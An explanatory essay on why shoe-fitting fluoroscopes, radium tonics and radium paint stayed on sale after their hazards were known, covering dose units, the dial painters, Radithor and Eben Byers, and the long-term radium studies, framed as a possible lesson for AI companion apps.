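# Why hazardous radiation products stayed on sale after experts knew the danger, and what this implies for AI companion apps

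## Radiation, radium and the three products

In the early and middle twentieth century, shoe-fitting fluoroscopes, radium tonics and radium paint exposed the people who used or made them to ionizing radiation, which has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a cabinet in a shoe shop that showed a live X-ray picture of the customer's feet inside the shoes. Sellers recommended radium tonics, which were drinks containing dissolved radium, as general remedies. Radium paint glowed in the dark, and manufacturers put it on the dials of watches, clocks and aircraft instruments. Radiation from the three products reached the body by different routes.

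### Radiation from outside and from within

X-rays are invisible light of very short wavelength. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895, and by 1896 Thomas Edison had produced the first commercial fluoroscope (The Henry Ford, *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope*, 2025). A fluoroscope places part of the body between an X-ray tube and a screen that glows where the rays strike it. Bone absorbs more of the rays than muscle does, so the bones appear as moving shadows. The radiation stops as soon as the operator switches off the tube, and nothing stays in the body except any damage the rays have done.

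Radium, which Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898, is a metal whose atoms break down on their own, so its radiation cannot be switched off. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference page *Radionuclide Basics*, half of any quantity of radium-226 decays in 1,600 years, and half of any quantity of radium-228, which the early industry called mesothorium, decays in 5.75 years. Their decay products, including the gas radon, are also radioactive. Together, radium and its decay products give off alpha particles, which cannot get through the skin; beta particles, which mostly stop in it; and gamma rays, which pass through the body much as X-rays do.

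An alpha emitter is therefore nearly harmless on a shelf but dangerous if swallowed. Most household smoke detectors, for example, contain a speck of americium-241, another alpha emitter. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors*, two detectors in a home give each occupant less than 0.002 millirem of radiation a year, while a person who swallowed the source from one of them would receive 600 millirem, at least 300,000 times as much.

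Unlike most swallowed metals, radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds it into the skeleton. About 70 to 95% of the body's radium is in bone, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Fact Sheet #29 Radium-226 (226Ra)*. About 80% of swallowed radium soon leaves in the faeces, and the other 20% enters the blood (EPA, 2002). The body gradually excretes some of that 20% and keeps a portion in the bones for life.

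How large a portion is known from an unhappy source. In the early 1930s doctors injected radium into 32 patients, most of them with a diagnosis of what is now called schizophrenia, at the Elgin State Hospital in Illinois. Researchers measured some of the survivors again about twenty years later. Rowland's history of the American radium studies, which Argonne National Laboratory published, gives the formula that Norris and colleagues fitted to these patients in 1955. The fraction of radium still in the body *t* days after it entered the blood is

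R(t) = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

By this formula, about 2.5% of the radium remains after one year, 0.8% after ten and 0.5% after twenty. The body sheds most of the radium quickly and the rest very slowly. Of the radium still in the skeleton after ten years, 70% will remain ten years later, and the bone around it will have absorbed radiation the whole time.

### Early injury, late cancer, and the units

Radiation harms people by damaging cells. According to *About Health Effects of Radiation*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a damaged cell may repair itself, repair itself wrongly and live on in an altered form, or die. These outcomes lead to two kinds of illness that develop over very different timescales.

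If many cells die at once, the tissue fails, causing a burn, hair loss or radiation sickness. These injuries occur only above a threshold dose, and they get worse as the dose rises further. *Ionizing Radiation*, from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, puts the threshold for skin reddening at about 3 gray.

Cancer develops from altered cells that survive. It may appear years or decades after exposure, in only some of the people exposed, and a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe. Regulators set limits using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds some risk and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. The model fits bone cancer from radium poorly. Rowland reports that the risk of bone cancer in women appeared very low when less than 100 microcuries of radium-226 had entered the blood, and then rose with the square or cube of the amount.

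Four units recur in the literature on these products, some of them long out of fashion.

The **gray** is a unit of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. One gray equals 100 rad, an older unit. The EPA compares a dose of 0.75 gray, received over the whole body within minutes or hours, to 18,000 chest X-rays.

The **roentgen** (R) measures X-rays by the electric charge they free in air. One roentgen gives soft tissue a dose of roughly 0.01 gray, or about 240 chest X-rays by the same comparison.

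The **sievert** measures absorbed dose weighted by the harm it can do, so alpha particles count for more than X-rays. One sievert equals 100 rem. The average person receives about 3 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural background radiation in rocks, air and space, according to the United Nations estimate in ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026). WHO's *Ionizing radiation and health effects* puts the onset of radiation sickness at about 1 sievert. That is more than three centuries of background radiation received at once. The cancer risk from lower doses is harder to detect. If 100 people each received 100 millisieverts, on average one would develop cancer because of it and 42 would develop cancer anyway, according to an estimate by Angela McLean's team reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*.

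The **microcurie** (µCi) measures an amount of radioactive material, not a dose. One microcurie is the amount in which about 37,000 atoms decay every second. A microgram of radium-226 is about one microcurie, and a typical smoke detector contains at most about one microcurie of americium.

### The shoe-fitting fluoroscope

The machine was a simple wooden cabinet containing an X-ray tube. The customer stood with both feet in an opening near the bottom, roughly on top of the tube. *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from the radiation museum of Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU), gives the usual specification as a tube running at 50 kilovolts and 3 to 8 milliamperes, with a sheet of aluminium one millimetre thick between it and the feet. The aluminium removed only the weakest rays. The rest passed up through the feet and shoes to a fluorescent screen, which a child, a parent and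 the shop assistant could view together through three ports on top.

Some models had three intensities, the highest for men and the lowest for children. Most had a push-button timer that ended the exposure after 5 to 45 seconds, and the most common setting was 20 seconds. In measurements from the late 1940s, the feet received 7 to 14 roentgens in a 20-second exposure. That is less than a twentieth of the dose that reddens skin, so a customer would have noticed nothing. But many assistants were exposed repeatedly, because they reached into the beam to squeeze the shoe while looking at the screen, for one customer after another.

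The machine's inventor is uncertain, but Jacob Lowe, a Boston physician, has the best claim. During the First World War he built a device for X-raying the feet of injured servicemen without taking their boots off. He applied for a patent in February 1919 and showed a version for shoe shops at a retailers' convention in Boston in 1920, but did not receive the patent until January 1927. A biographical dictionary credits Matthew Adrian of Milwaukee with a patent in 1917, but ORAU found that Adrian did not apply until January 1923 and could find no mention of his machine before November 1922. Lowe assigned his own patent to Adrian's company, which has made the two stories harder to separate.

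Clarence Karrer, also of Milwaukee, told an acquaintance that he had built the first shoe-fitting fluoroscope in about 1924, when Lowe's machine was already four years old, and had given it up because radiologists complained that it lowered the dignity of their profession. In Britain, where the fluoroscope was called the Pedoscope, its makers claimed at the end of 1925 that their machine had been in daily use for five years, though its patent application dates only from 1924. A newspaper of January 1922 describes X-ray apparatus in an Oxford Street shoe shop, but it apparently made pictures on plates rather than a live image. *Baring the Sole* (Duffin and Hayter, 2000), the standard history, leaves the question of who was first more or less open. Shops were using the machines by 1920, and in the early 1950s there were roughly 10,000 in the United States, 3,000 in the United Kingdom and 1,000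 in Canada.

### Radium tonics

The idea of drinking radium came out of spa medicine. In 1903 J. J. Thomson reported that well water was radioactive, and other scientists soon found the same at many of the famous health springs. According to *Radioactive Curative Devices and Spas* (Frame, 1989), the radioactivity came from radon, which radium in the ground gives off, and many doctors and scientists concluded that radon had been curing the spas' visitors.

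Radon soon decays or escapes into the air, so water bottled at the spring lost it before anyone could drink it. Manufacturers responded by selling devices that added radon to water at home. The most popular in America was the Revigator, a jar of radium-bearing ore based on a 1912 patent, in which drinking water stood overnight and took up radon. The American Medical Association worried that charlatans were cheating the public with devices that produced too little radon, and from 1916 it refused to approve any device that yielded less than about 2 microcuries of radon per litre of water a day.

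A drink containing radium differs from radon water because radium stays in the skeleton. American advertisers were offering radium preparations for internal use by 1916. William Bailey, a businessman who falsely called himself a doctor, had already sold radium tablets and a radium device worn over the glands when he set up Bailey Radium Laboratories in East Orange, New Jersey. He made Radithor, the best-known brand, there from 1925 to about 1930, according to the dates in ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*.

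The product was a half-ounce bottle of triple-distilled water that Bailey guaranteed to contain at least 1 microcurie each of radium-226 and radium-228. The water did contain radium, which made it dangerous. Bailey sold the bottles in cases of 30, a month's supply. A customer who drank one a day swallowed at least 60 microcuries in the month, and at the usual rate of absorption about 12 of them passed into the blood.

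### Radium paint

Radium paint is a mixture of a radium salt and powdered zinc sulphide, with a little gum or lacquer to make it stick. When an alpha particle from the radium strikes a zinc sulphide crystal, it frees electrons. These travel to impurity atoms, such as copper or silver, and release energy there as light. The paint glows all night without needing daylight to charge it.

Luminous paint needs very little radium. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) gives the New Jersey recipe as about 1 milligram of radium to 30 or 40 grams of zinc sulphide. Ship and aircraft instruments used stronger mixtures. Over time, alpha particles damage the zinc sulphide crystals and the glow fades, but the radium decays so slowly that a dial that went dark decades ago is almost as radioactive as when it was new.

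A radium watch posed little risk to its owner. British measurements in 1956 averaged 0.2 microcuries per watch, and the case stops the alpha particles. Frame's *Radioluminescent Paint* cites an estimate of about 3 millirem (0.03 millisieverts) a year to the wearer's reproductive organs.

Most of the dial painters were young women. They applied the paint by hand, and their brushes would not keep the sharp point needed for the fine strokes of a 2 or an 8. Cloth and fingers were too harsh for shaping the point, so the women used their lips. Some factories taught this lip-pointing to new workers, and instructors sometimes swallowed paint to persuade them it was harmless. By one estimate, a painter took in a few hundred to a few thousand microcuries of radium a year. A thousand microcuries is the activity of 500 bottles of Radithor.

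William Hammer, an American inventor, mixed radium with zinc sulphide in 1902 and painted watch and clock dials with it, but neglected to patent the idea. George Kunz, a gemologist at Tiffany & Company, applied for a patent in September 1903. According to Rowland, the Ansonia Clock Company of New York was the first American firm to sell goods with radium paint. The trade stayed small until 1913, when Sabin von Sochocky, a physician, developed his own paint and sold about 2,000 watches with it. In 1914 by most accounts, or 1915 according to Rowland, he and George Willis, another physician, founded the company that became the U.S. Radium Corporation.

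The First World War brought large military orders, and the company also sold the public a kit for painting things at home. Argonne National Laboratory reports that American manufacturers had made more than one million luminous watches and clocks by 1920, while Frame reports more than four million. Both take their figure from *Scientific American* of that year.

### The question

Evidence that these products could injure people built up while they were on sale, and a common account holds that all three stayed on sale for decades after experts knew of the danger. How long did each one stay on sale once experts knew enough to act, and why? The delay may have occurred because the harm came late and was spread thinly over many people, because the products made money, because the evidence was disputed (honestly or otherwise), or because no law covered them. The answers determine whether the history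 of radium and X-rays is any guide to the AI companion apps now on sale, which are chatbots designed for a continuing personal, emotional or romantic relationship with the user.

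## What experts knew, and when

How long a product outlasted expert knowledge depends on what counts as knowledge. A physicist who knows that X-rays burn skin does not thereby know how much radiation a cabinet in a shoe shop gives off. It helps to separate four stages:

1. Hazard known: researchers have shown that this kind of exposure can injure people.
2. Product measured: someone has measured the exposure that this particular product gives.
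3. Risk quantified: researchers can say how much harm follows from a given dose.
4. Warning agreed: professional or official bodies have advised against the product, or against the way people use it.

Professional bodies can warn against a product before anyone can reliably estimate its risk. In the United States, they warned against the shoe-fitting fluoroscope several years before such an estimate was possible.

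Public alarm can run ahead of expert concern as well as behind it. In February 1898 a Denver doctor named Stover complained to the local medical society, in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, that "an unfortunate fear of burns from the X-ray" was hampering the city's surgeons. Stover blamed the newspapers, which had run lurid stories about a young woman who lost the hair on one side of her head and a local operator with burned hands.

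A firm's private knowledge is also a separate category, because nobody else can act on it. The president of the U.S. Radium Corporation later wrote that a Harvard investigator had told the company on 3 June 1924 that radium looked suspicious. At the company's request, the investigators held back their paper until 1925. The dates below mark when knowledge became open, which was later than when the company was first warned.

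### X-rays: an old hazard and a late measurement

Doctors learned that X-rays injure people almost as soon as they began using them. The first case report of skin damage came within a year of Röntgen's discovery, according to *Radiation Protection in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a recent survey of surgeons. Clarence Dally, who assisted Edison with the first fluoroscopes, died of cancer in 1904 (Lee and Fleming, 2025, *X-ray vision in 2025*).

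By 1911 specialists knew that putting a hand in a fluoroscope's beam was dangerous, a risk that shoe shop assistants would later run. Doctors examining the abdomen under a fluoroscope would press on it by hand to bring out the shadows of the organs, which exposed the hand to the beam. *A New Instrument (Distinguisher) for Radioscopy* (1912) describes Guido Holzknecht's remedy, a crank-shaped rod with a spoon at one end to do the pressing. The handle came round to the front of the screen, where lead glass shielded the doctor's fingers. Nine years later shoe shops began to install fluoroscopes without giving their assistants any such tool.

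Numerical limits came in the 1930s, when an American committee (1931) and an international one (1934) recommended "tolerance doses" of between 0.1 and 0.2 roentgen a day, which were thought to cause no visible injury. The committees meant these limits for people who worked with radiation day after day, not for customers who put both feet in a machine for 20 seconds a few times a year.

In 1946, the American Standards Association set exposure limits for customers using shoe-fitting fluoroscopes. According to ORAU, the rule allowed 2 roentgens to the feet in a five-second exposure and 12 such exposures a year for a child, or 24 roentgens in all. The drafters must have had some idea of how much radiation the machines delivered, although the first surveys appeared only afterwards. Wisconsin 101's *the rise and fall of shoe fitting fluroscopes*, an account from a state history project, also dates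 the first real data on shop exposures to the late 1940s.

The earliest of these surveys, of machines in Detroit in 1948, measured 16 to 75 roentgens a minute at the feet, according to Duffin and Hayter's history. At the usual 20-second setting, that comes to between 5 and 25 roentgens.

C. R. Williams published higher figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1949, with rates at the feet of 0.5 to 5.8 roentgens a second. Even the weakest machine broke the 1946 standard, giving 2.5 roentgens in five seconds. The strongest gave 116 roentgens in 20 seconds. Three such exposures would have taken a customer's feet past the 3 gray or so at which skin reddens, though there is no record of a customer being burned. Williams also measured more than 100 milliroentgens (thousandths of a roentgen) an hour in the shop, ten feet in front of the machine. The same issue carried a companion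 paper by L. H. Hempelmann on the potential dangers of uncontrolled use.

In 1950 H. Bavley concentrated on stray radiation, taking readings 18 inches above the floor. The average was 60 milliroentgens an hour nine inches from the sides of the cabinet. It was higher five feet in front, at 114, presumably because radiation escaped through the opening for the feet. The beam was on for only 20 seconds at a time, so someone standing five feet in front received about 0.6 milliroentgens from each fitting. That person would have needed some 160 fittings in a day to reach the stricter of the 1930s limits.

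Leon Lewis and Paul Caplan, writing in *California Medicine* in January 1950, put the average dose to the feet at 13 roentgens in 20 seconds. Sales assistants received an average of 7 milliroentgens a week at pelvis height, and at most 95, below the limit of 300 that American, British and Canadian experts had recommended the year before. An assistant's trunk was therefore safe enough by the standards of the time, but a reading taken at the pelvis does not show how much radiation the hands received.

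ORAU cites measurements from the late 1940s in which a customer's pelvis received between 30 and 170 millirem per fitting. The higher dose is about what the committees of the 1930s had allowed a radiologist to receive in a whole day.

British measurements came several years later. In August 1956, E. D. Dyson reported in the *British Medical Journal* that Pedoscopes gave roughly a tenth of the American dose. The European Society of Radiology's *Shoe Salesmen + X-rays = ‘Pedoscope’* gives the range of published measurements as 12 to 107 roentgens a minute, which leaves out both Williams's worst machines, at nearly 350, and a typical Pedoscope, at about 4. A customer's dose could differ almost a hundredfold from one shop to another.

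Warnings followed quickly once there were numbers. By the early 1950s the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, the American College of Surgeons, the New York Academy of Medicine and the American College of Radiology had all issued warnings. In Britain the Medical Research Council, the state's medical research funder, advised in 1956 that shops should stop using the machines unless a doctor had prescribed the X-ray for an orthopaedic reason. National Museums Scotland dates this advice to 1958, but Hansard (1956), the record of debates in Parliament, shows Barnett Stross, a member, asking the Home Secretary about it on 19 June 1956. Stross was still pressing ministers the following March, when he called the machines useless as well as undesirable (Hansard, 1957).

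The cancer risk from small doses was the last to be settled. Doctors could estimate the thresholds for reddened skin and damaged bone from their patients, but measuring the chance of cancer from a small dose required large populations and long follow-up. *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain* dates the first authoritative national reviews of radiation's potential to harm populations to 1956. Lewis and Caplan had already written in 1950 that some radiation injuries seemed to occur by chance, with no threshold, and that if so, no exposure was absolutely safe.

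### Radium: a known dose and an unknown hazard

Radium experts knew early that it could injure people from outside the body. Noah Dorsey, who ran the radium section of the US Bureau of Standards, burned his hands over six and a half years of handling radium. Elizabeth Hughes, who joined the section in 1919, later testified that Dorsey had warned her of the danger from the start.

In 1922 the Public Health Service began an 18-month study of 12 people in that section. According to Coursey, the investigators took regular blood samples, expecting to find bone marrow damage, and attached dental X-ray film to the workers' bodies to see where the radiation fell. The film showed that the forehead was receiving a large dose, and the section changed its methods at once. But the investigators did not realize that radium would settle in bones and teeth. When their report came out in December 1923, some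 of the best-informed people in the United States were protecting themselves from the radium they handled but had not considered the danger of swallowing it.

Many doctors thought that swallowing or injecting radium helped patients. Frederick Proescher, who directed the research laboratory of a Pittsburgh radium producer, reported in 1913 and 1914 on injecting it into 34 people. He found that patients tolerated up to 1,000 microcuries well, and estimated the fatal dose at 60,000. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the U.S. Radium Corporation, drank radium himself to see how fast it would leave his body.

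Problems with their teeth first raised suspicion about the dial painters' work. In 1924 the dentist Theodor Blum described a stubborn infection of the lower jawbone in a painter and called it "radium jaw". In May 1925 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company, told the American Medical Association of 5 dead and 12 living people with infected jaws and marked anaemia. A cluster of that size in one trade was hard to explain by chance, but neither Blum nor Hoffman had shown that the patients had radium in their bodies.

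Harrison Martland, the chief medical examiner of Essex County, New Jersey, showed it that summer with an electroscope, an instrument in which an electric charge holds a thin metal leaf away from its support. Radiation makes the surrounding air conduct electricity, so the charge leaks away and the leaf falls back, faster when the radiation is stronger. On 5 June 1925 Edwin Leman, a chemist at U.S. Radium, died of anaemia. Martland did the autopsy with the help of Sabin von Sochocky, the paint's inventor, and found raised levels of radium in several organs. Von Sochocky suggested that they examine the painters too.

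Sarah Maillefer, a painter, was already gravely ill when Martland and von Sochocky set an electroscope 46 centimetres above her chest to detect gamma rays from her body. They also tested her breath, because radium in the bones gives off radon, which passes into the blood and leaves through the lungs. After she died on 18 June, Martland burned samples of her bone to ash to estimate the radium in them. He also laid bone samples against dental film, which the radiation darkened.

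The paper that followed described three people, one dead, one ill and one still healthy, all of them radioactive. The healthy case matters most because it showed that radium could be detected in a painter before she had symptoms.

Martland got some things wrong. He thought radium collected mainly in the spleen, marrow and liver, and that the jaw decayed because specks of paint on the gums stirred up bacteria. At a meeting in October 1925, Frederick Flinn, an industrial hygienist hired by U.S. Radium, objected that his own tests had found radium chiefly in the mineral part of bone, and he was right about that. He also asked why patients injected with radium did not get diseased jaws, a reasonable question at the time.

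Flinn had also estimated how much paint the women swallowed. At a factory where painters pointed their brushes on cloths, he had them save the cloths for a week. From these he calculated that a painter who used her lips instead could swallow 500 milligrams of paint a day. Argonne National Laboratory's history converts this to 13 to 17 microcuries of radium a day using Martland's recipe for the paint, or 2.5 using a government investigator's figure.

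Better evidence accumulated over the next few years. In October 1927 doctors exhumed the painter Amelia Maggia, who had died in 1922, and found 48.4 micrograms of radium in her body. In April 1928 Hughes, by then working for the lawyer of five painters who were suing U.S. Radium, had each painter breathe onto a clean screen of zinc sulphide under a microscope. In the dark, alpha particles from the radon in their breath made the screen sparkle, just as radium did in the paint.

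Bone cancer appeared next. In 1929 Martland and a colleague reported two cases among 15 women whose deaths they attributed to radium, far too many for such a rare disease. By 1931 Martland had counted five cases among 18 dead workers from the same plant, and wrote that the painters' cases proved that radiation could cause cancer.

After visiting 31 plants and finding 23 deaths, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics suggested in 1929 that the country did not need radium dials and should prohibit making and importing them. The Public Health Service examined several hundred workers in 1929 and 1930. In 1933 it published 28 recommendations for safer working methods, a much weaker demand than prohibition.

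There was no numerical limit for radium in the body until the work of Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Evans had each subject bend into an arc one metre from a Geiger counter, first facing it and then facing away. He also measured a radium source with and without the body in front of it, to find how much radiation the body absorbed. He then added the radon in the breath to get the total radium in the body. By 1940 there were dependable measurements of 27 people. The seven who carried 0.5 microcuries or less had no symptoms, while the 20 who carried between 1.2 and 23 microcuries all did.

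In 1941 a committee of nine, including Evans, Martland, Flinn and Failla, set the limit at 0.1 microcuries. They chose a level they would have been comfortable with their own wives and daughters carrying, but they left this test out of the published handbook.

The margin was wider than it looks. Many of the 27 had carried their radium for 20 years or more, by which time the body keeps only about 0.5% of what entered the blood. Someone with 0.5 microcuries left had therefore started with about 100, the level at which Argonne later found that bone cancer risk began to rise. The committee applied its limit to the amount in the body at any time, so a worker who stayed within it could never come near 100 microcuries. Still, 27 people is a small sample for a national standard, and it provides little evidence of how often a given dose causes cancer.

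### How long each product lasted

The table gives the year each product reached each stage and how many years later it left the market. It lists lip-pointing separately from radium paint because the practice ended long before the paint left the market.

| Product | Left the market | Hazard known | Product measured | Risk quantified | Warning agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe-fitting fluoroscope, United States | about 1960 | 1896 (64 years) | 1948 (12) | 1956 (4) | about 1950 (10) |
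| Shoe-fitting fluoroscope, Britain | 1970 or later | 1896 (74 or more) | 1956 (14 or more) | 1956 (14 or more) | 1956 (14 or more) |
| Radium tonics (Radithor) | 1932 | 1925 (7) | 1925 (7) | 1941 (already gone) | 1932 (0) |
| Lip-pointing | about 1926 | 1925 (1) | 1925 (1) | 1941 (already gone) | 1929 (already gone) |
| Radium paint | after 1959 | 1925 (34 or more) | 1925 (34 or more) | 1941 (18 or more) | 1929 (30 or more) |

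Some of the end dates are uncertain. ORAU says the fluoroscope was gone from American shops by 1960. Lawrence (2008) reports that 33 states had banned it by 1970 and the others had strict rules, so a few machines may have remained in use through the 1960s. For Britain, the Science Museum Group's *'Pedoscope' shoe-fitting X-ray viewer* describes the machines as a fairly common sight until the 1960s, while Duffin and Hayter found some still in use in 1970 and National Museums Scotland dates the phase-out to the 1970s. Recorded sales of Radithor stop in 1930, which would cut the tonic's seven years to five, but the brand finally ended when a prominent customer died in 1932.

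Radium tonics stayed on sale for five to seven years after experts knew the danger, so the claim that all three products did so for decades is wrong. That was still a long time to sell a poison, but for most of it the published evidence concerned factory workers rather than people who drank radium as a remedy.

For the fluoroscope, the claim is true only if we count from when experts knew the general hazard. Even then, 64 years is too long, because the machine was not in shops until 1920. A fairer figure is the 40 years it was on sale in the United States, all after doctors knew that X-rays cause burns and cancer. Counting from the first published measurements, the US lag was about 12 years, and many states and cities acted sooner. Britain took longer from either starting point, though its machines were weaker.

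Radium paint has the best claim to having stayed on sale for decades after experts knew it was hazardous, but the worst danger from it, lip-pointing, ended soonest. Most American factories stopped the practice around 1926, within about a year of Martland's measurements. Companies were still hiring dial workers after 1959, but Argonne knew of no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the trade after 1925. The work had become much less dangerous, but some radium still got into workers' bodies. In the Public Health Service survey, one person who had started after the beginning of 1927 already carried 3.5 micrograms, 35 times the later limit.

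### Should experts have worked it out sooner?

The 12-year figure for the fluoroscope makes the experts look better than they should, because they could have measured the machines earlier and did not need measurements to recognize the danger to shop assistants' hands. Physicists already had instruments for measuring X-rays and a unit for the results, and by 1934 they had tolerance doses for comparison. Assistants reached into the beam dozens of times a day. Radiologists knew before the first machine was sold that this was dangerous, because the pioneers had lost their fingers that way and Holzknecht had built his tool for that reason.

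The case that experts knew of the danger is weaker for customers. Whether a few seconds of X-rays a year would harm a child's feet depended on the dose, which nobody could have guessed well because the output of shoe-fitting machines varied so much. Experts in the 1930s also believed that doses below some level caused no injury. An expert who had measured a typical machine in 1935 might well have judged it acceptable, as the American Standards Association in effect did in 1946 when it allowed a child 24 roentgens a year. Measurements from 1948 to 1950 added evidence that most machines failed to meet even that generous standard, and ORAU cites surveys in which more than 60% failed.

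Shoe-fitting X-ray machines did little or nothing to improve the fit of shoes, so even a small and uncertain risk was hard to defend. Experts could have reached that conclusion in 1920 without knowing the dose, but few seem to have tried.

Bailey printed the radium content of his tonics on the label, so the missing information was that radium was hazardous. Before 1924 a chemist might have reasoned that an element so like calcium would lodge in the skeleton and irradiate it for life. But doctors had injected thousands of patients with radium and seen no obvious harm. Flinn's question about those patients took decades to answer. Argonne traced 29 people whom one Midwestern physician had treated with radium and found that five had developed bone cancer.

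After 1925 this excuse was no longer valid. Martland had found radium in people who had swallowed it, and they were ill or dying. A customer who drank one bottle of Radithor a day swallowed at least 2 microcuries. That was between an eighth and four-fifths of the daily intake of a painter who pointed the brush with their lips, depending on whose recipe for the paint is right. Making this comparison required Flinn's figure for the paint, the paint's recipe and the label on the bottle.

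## Delayed and thinly spread harm

Radiation rarely hurts anyone at the moment of exposure, which is the most obvious of the proposed reasons why the three products stayed on sale. The latency, or time between an exposure and the illness it causes, could be most of a lifetime for bone cancer from radium. In the American records, these cancers appeared between 5 and 63 years after the patient first took in radium.

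People can forget an exposure in that time. Around 1929 an American physician began giving his wife and two young sons a daily glass of radium water as a tonic, and continued for about two years. When doctors examined the elder son in the early 1950s, he had no memory of taking radium. He remembered the daily glass only after researchers found in a chemist's old files that another doctor had treated his father with radium. His younger brother developed a cancer in the air spaces of the skull in 1981, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

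Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly over many people that nobody can trace a single case to its cause. It often accompanies latency, which delays knowledge of the danger. Dial painting had gone on for several years before painters began to die, and until then doctors had little to notice. Diffuse harm can delay action even after experts know of the danger, because nobody can identify a person the product has injured. The lags for these products are counted from the date experts knew, so diffuse harm is a likelier explanation for them than latency.

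An identified victim is a particular person whose illness others can trace to the product, as Martland traced Sarah Maillefer's to radium. A statistical victim is one of an estimated number of people who will fall ill, though nobody will ever know which people they are. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that the public will give far more to save a named child than to prevent a death known only as a statistic.

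The tonics seriously harmed a few of their buyers. Radium paint maimed and killed workers but did almost nothing to the people who wore the watches. The shoe-shop fluoroscope exposed millions of customers to a small risk each and injured a handful of the people who worked with it. Roughly, the delay in acting on a known danger was longer where the harm was spread more thinly, though three products are too few to prove a link. Lip-pointing produced named victims in one New Jersey town and ended within about a year of Martland's measurements. The watches and fluoroscopes produced hardly any named victims among customers and stayed on sale much longer.

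### What the radium studies found

Most of the evidence on radium's long-term effects comes from finding and measuring people who had taken it in. Robley Evans began measuring them in the 1930s, and when the programme at MIT closed in 1969, its files went to Argonne's Center for Human Radiobiology. Staff found dial workers through employment lists, company photographs and the memories of former colleagues. They measured the radium left in each person's body and used the result to calculate how much had originally entered the blood. They also exhumed some of the dead. By the end of 1990 the files held 2,403 measured cases. About four-fifths were dial workers, and the others included patients, radium chemists and people who had drunk tonics. Staff meant to follow everyone until death, but the US Department of Energy ended the study in 1993, when more than 1,000 of the measured people were still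 alive.

Argonne's cancer tables cover 2,383 of these people. Sixty-four of them developed bone cancer, and 32 developed cancer in the sinuses or the air cells behind the ear, where radon from the surrounding bone collects.

The bone cancers were concentrated among people with the heaviest intakes. Radium-228 causes more bone cancer per microcurie than radium-226, so the researchers counted each microcurie of it as 2.5 microcuries of radium-226 and ranked everyone by the total. Nearly a quarter of the 282 people with the highest totals had bone cancer, 64 in all, compared with none of the other 2,101. The lowest total in any bone cancer patient was 100 µCi, in a painter who started work in 1918. Her cancer was the one that took 63 years to appear.

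Above about 100 µCi, doubling a woman's intake multiplied her risk by between four and eight. A woman who absorbed 1,000 µCi had a 30 to 50% chance of a radium cancer. Men seem to have fared better, and nobody knows why. A formula that Argonne fitted to data on female painters predicted about 11 bone cancers among 347 men who had taken in radium from other sources, but only 3 occurred.

Dial workers hired after 1925, when lip-pointing was ending, had no known radium cancers. Of 1,242 women who started between 1930 and 1949, 350 had died by the end of 1989, close to the 343 deaths expected at ordinary rates.

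Among 1,301 women who started as painters before 1930, 85 died of radium cancers, and the group lost an average of 1.8 years of life. Excluding those 85, 724 women died, against an expected 755. A painter who did not get either of the two radium cancers therefore lived about as long as other women of her age. Robert Rowland, who had directed the center, thought the study's most important finding might be that most people with radium in their bodies came to no recognizable harm.

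The sample is biased in both directions. Some of the painters who swallowed the most radium died within a few years, before anyone could enrol them, so the survival figures leave out some of the worst harm. Many other people came to the researchers' attention because they were already ill, which exaggerates the risk. One analysis of 1,468 female painters included 42 bone cancers, but only 13 remained when Rowland and his colleagues limited it to the 1,257 women who had lived at least two years after their first measurement. The steep curve fitted both groups, but a straight line also fitted the smaller group.

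The cause of a common disease such as breast cancer was hard to establish even among dial painters, whom scientists had studied for decades. Of 377 dial painters who had died by the end of 1985 from causes other than the known radium cancers, 26 had died of breast cancer, compared with an expected 16. Gamma rays were a plausible cause, because the pots of paint on the women's desks gave them off at about chest height. But the breast cancer death rate did not rise with estimated gamma-ray exposure. In a separate comparison of factory towns, breast cancer deaths were higher than expected in Orange and Ottawa but only 15% of the expected number in Waterbury. Argonne concluded that breast cancer was elevated among these women and that the cause was unknown.

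Martland, by contrast, had needed only two bone cancers among 15 dead women. About 750 people in a million naturally get bone cancer in their lifetime, so a group of 15 would be expected to have about a hundredth of a case. If radium had caused only breast cancer, it might have killed even more painters without anyone noticing.

### Eben Byers

The best-known victim of a radium tonic was Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh businessman who had won the US amateur golf championship in 1906. According to Devanney's newsletter article on radiation dose limits, *Eben Byers and Radiothor*, Byers fell from his train berth in 1927 and injured his arm. The arm healed badly, and in January 1928 his doctor prescribed the tonic, Radithor. Byers felt better straight away, which gave him a reason to keep drinking it.

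He died in 1932, and the recorded causes were decay of the jawbone, a brain abscess, anaemia and pneumonia. His dose was so large that it destroyed tissue within about four years, before cancer could develop.

Gettler and Norris, who published the autopsy findings in 1933, reported that Byers had drunk about 1,400 bottles and that his body held 74 µCi of radium. When researchers exhumed him in 1965 they found only 6.1 µCi, which Argonne treats as the true figure. From it Argonne calculated that 349 µCi of radium-226 and 600 µCi of radium-228 had entered his blood. About 20% of swallowed radium gets that far, so the amount he drank was:

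349 + 600 = 949 µCi absorbed

949 ÷ 0.20 = 4,745 µCi swallowed, or about 5,000

At 2 µCi a bottle, 1,400 bottles would have supplied only 2,800 µCi. Argonne suggests that Byers drank more than Gettler and Norris thought, which would work out to about 2,400 bottles at that strength.

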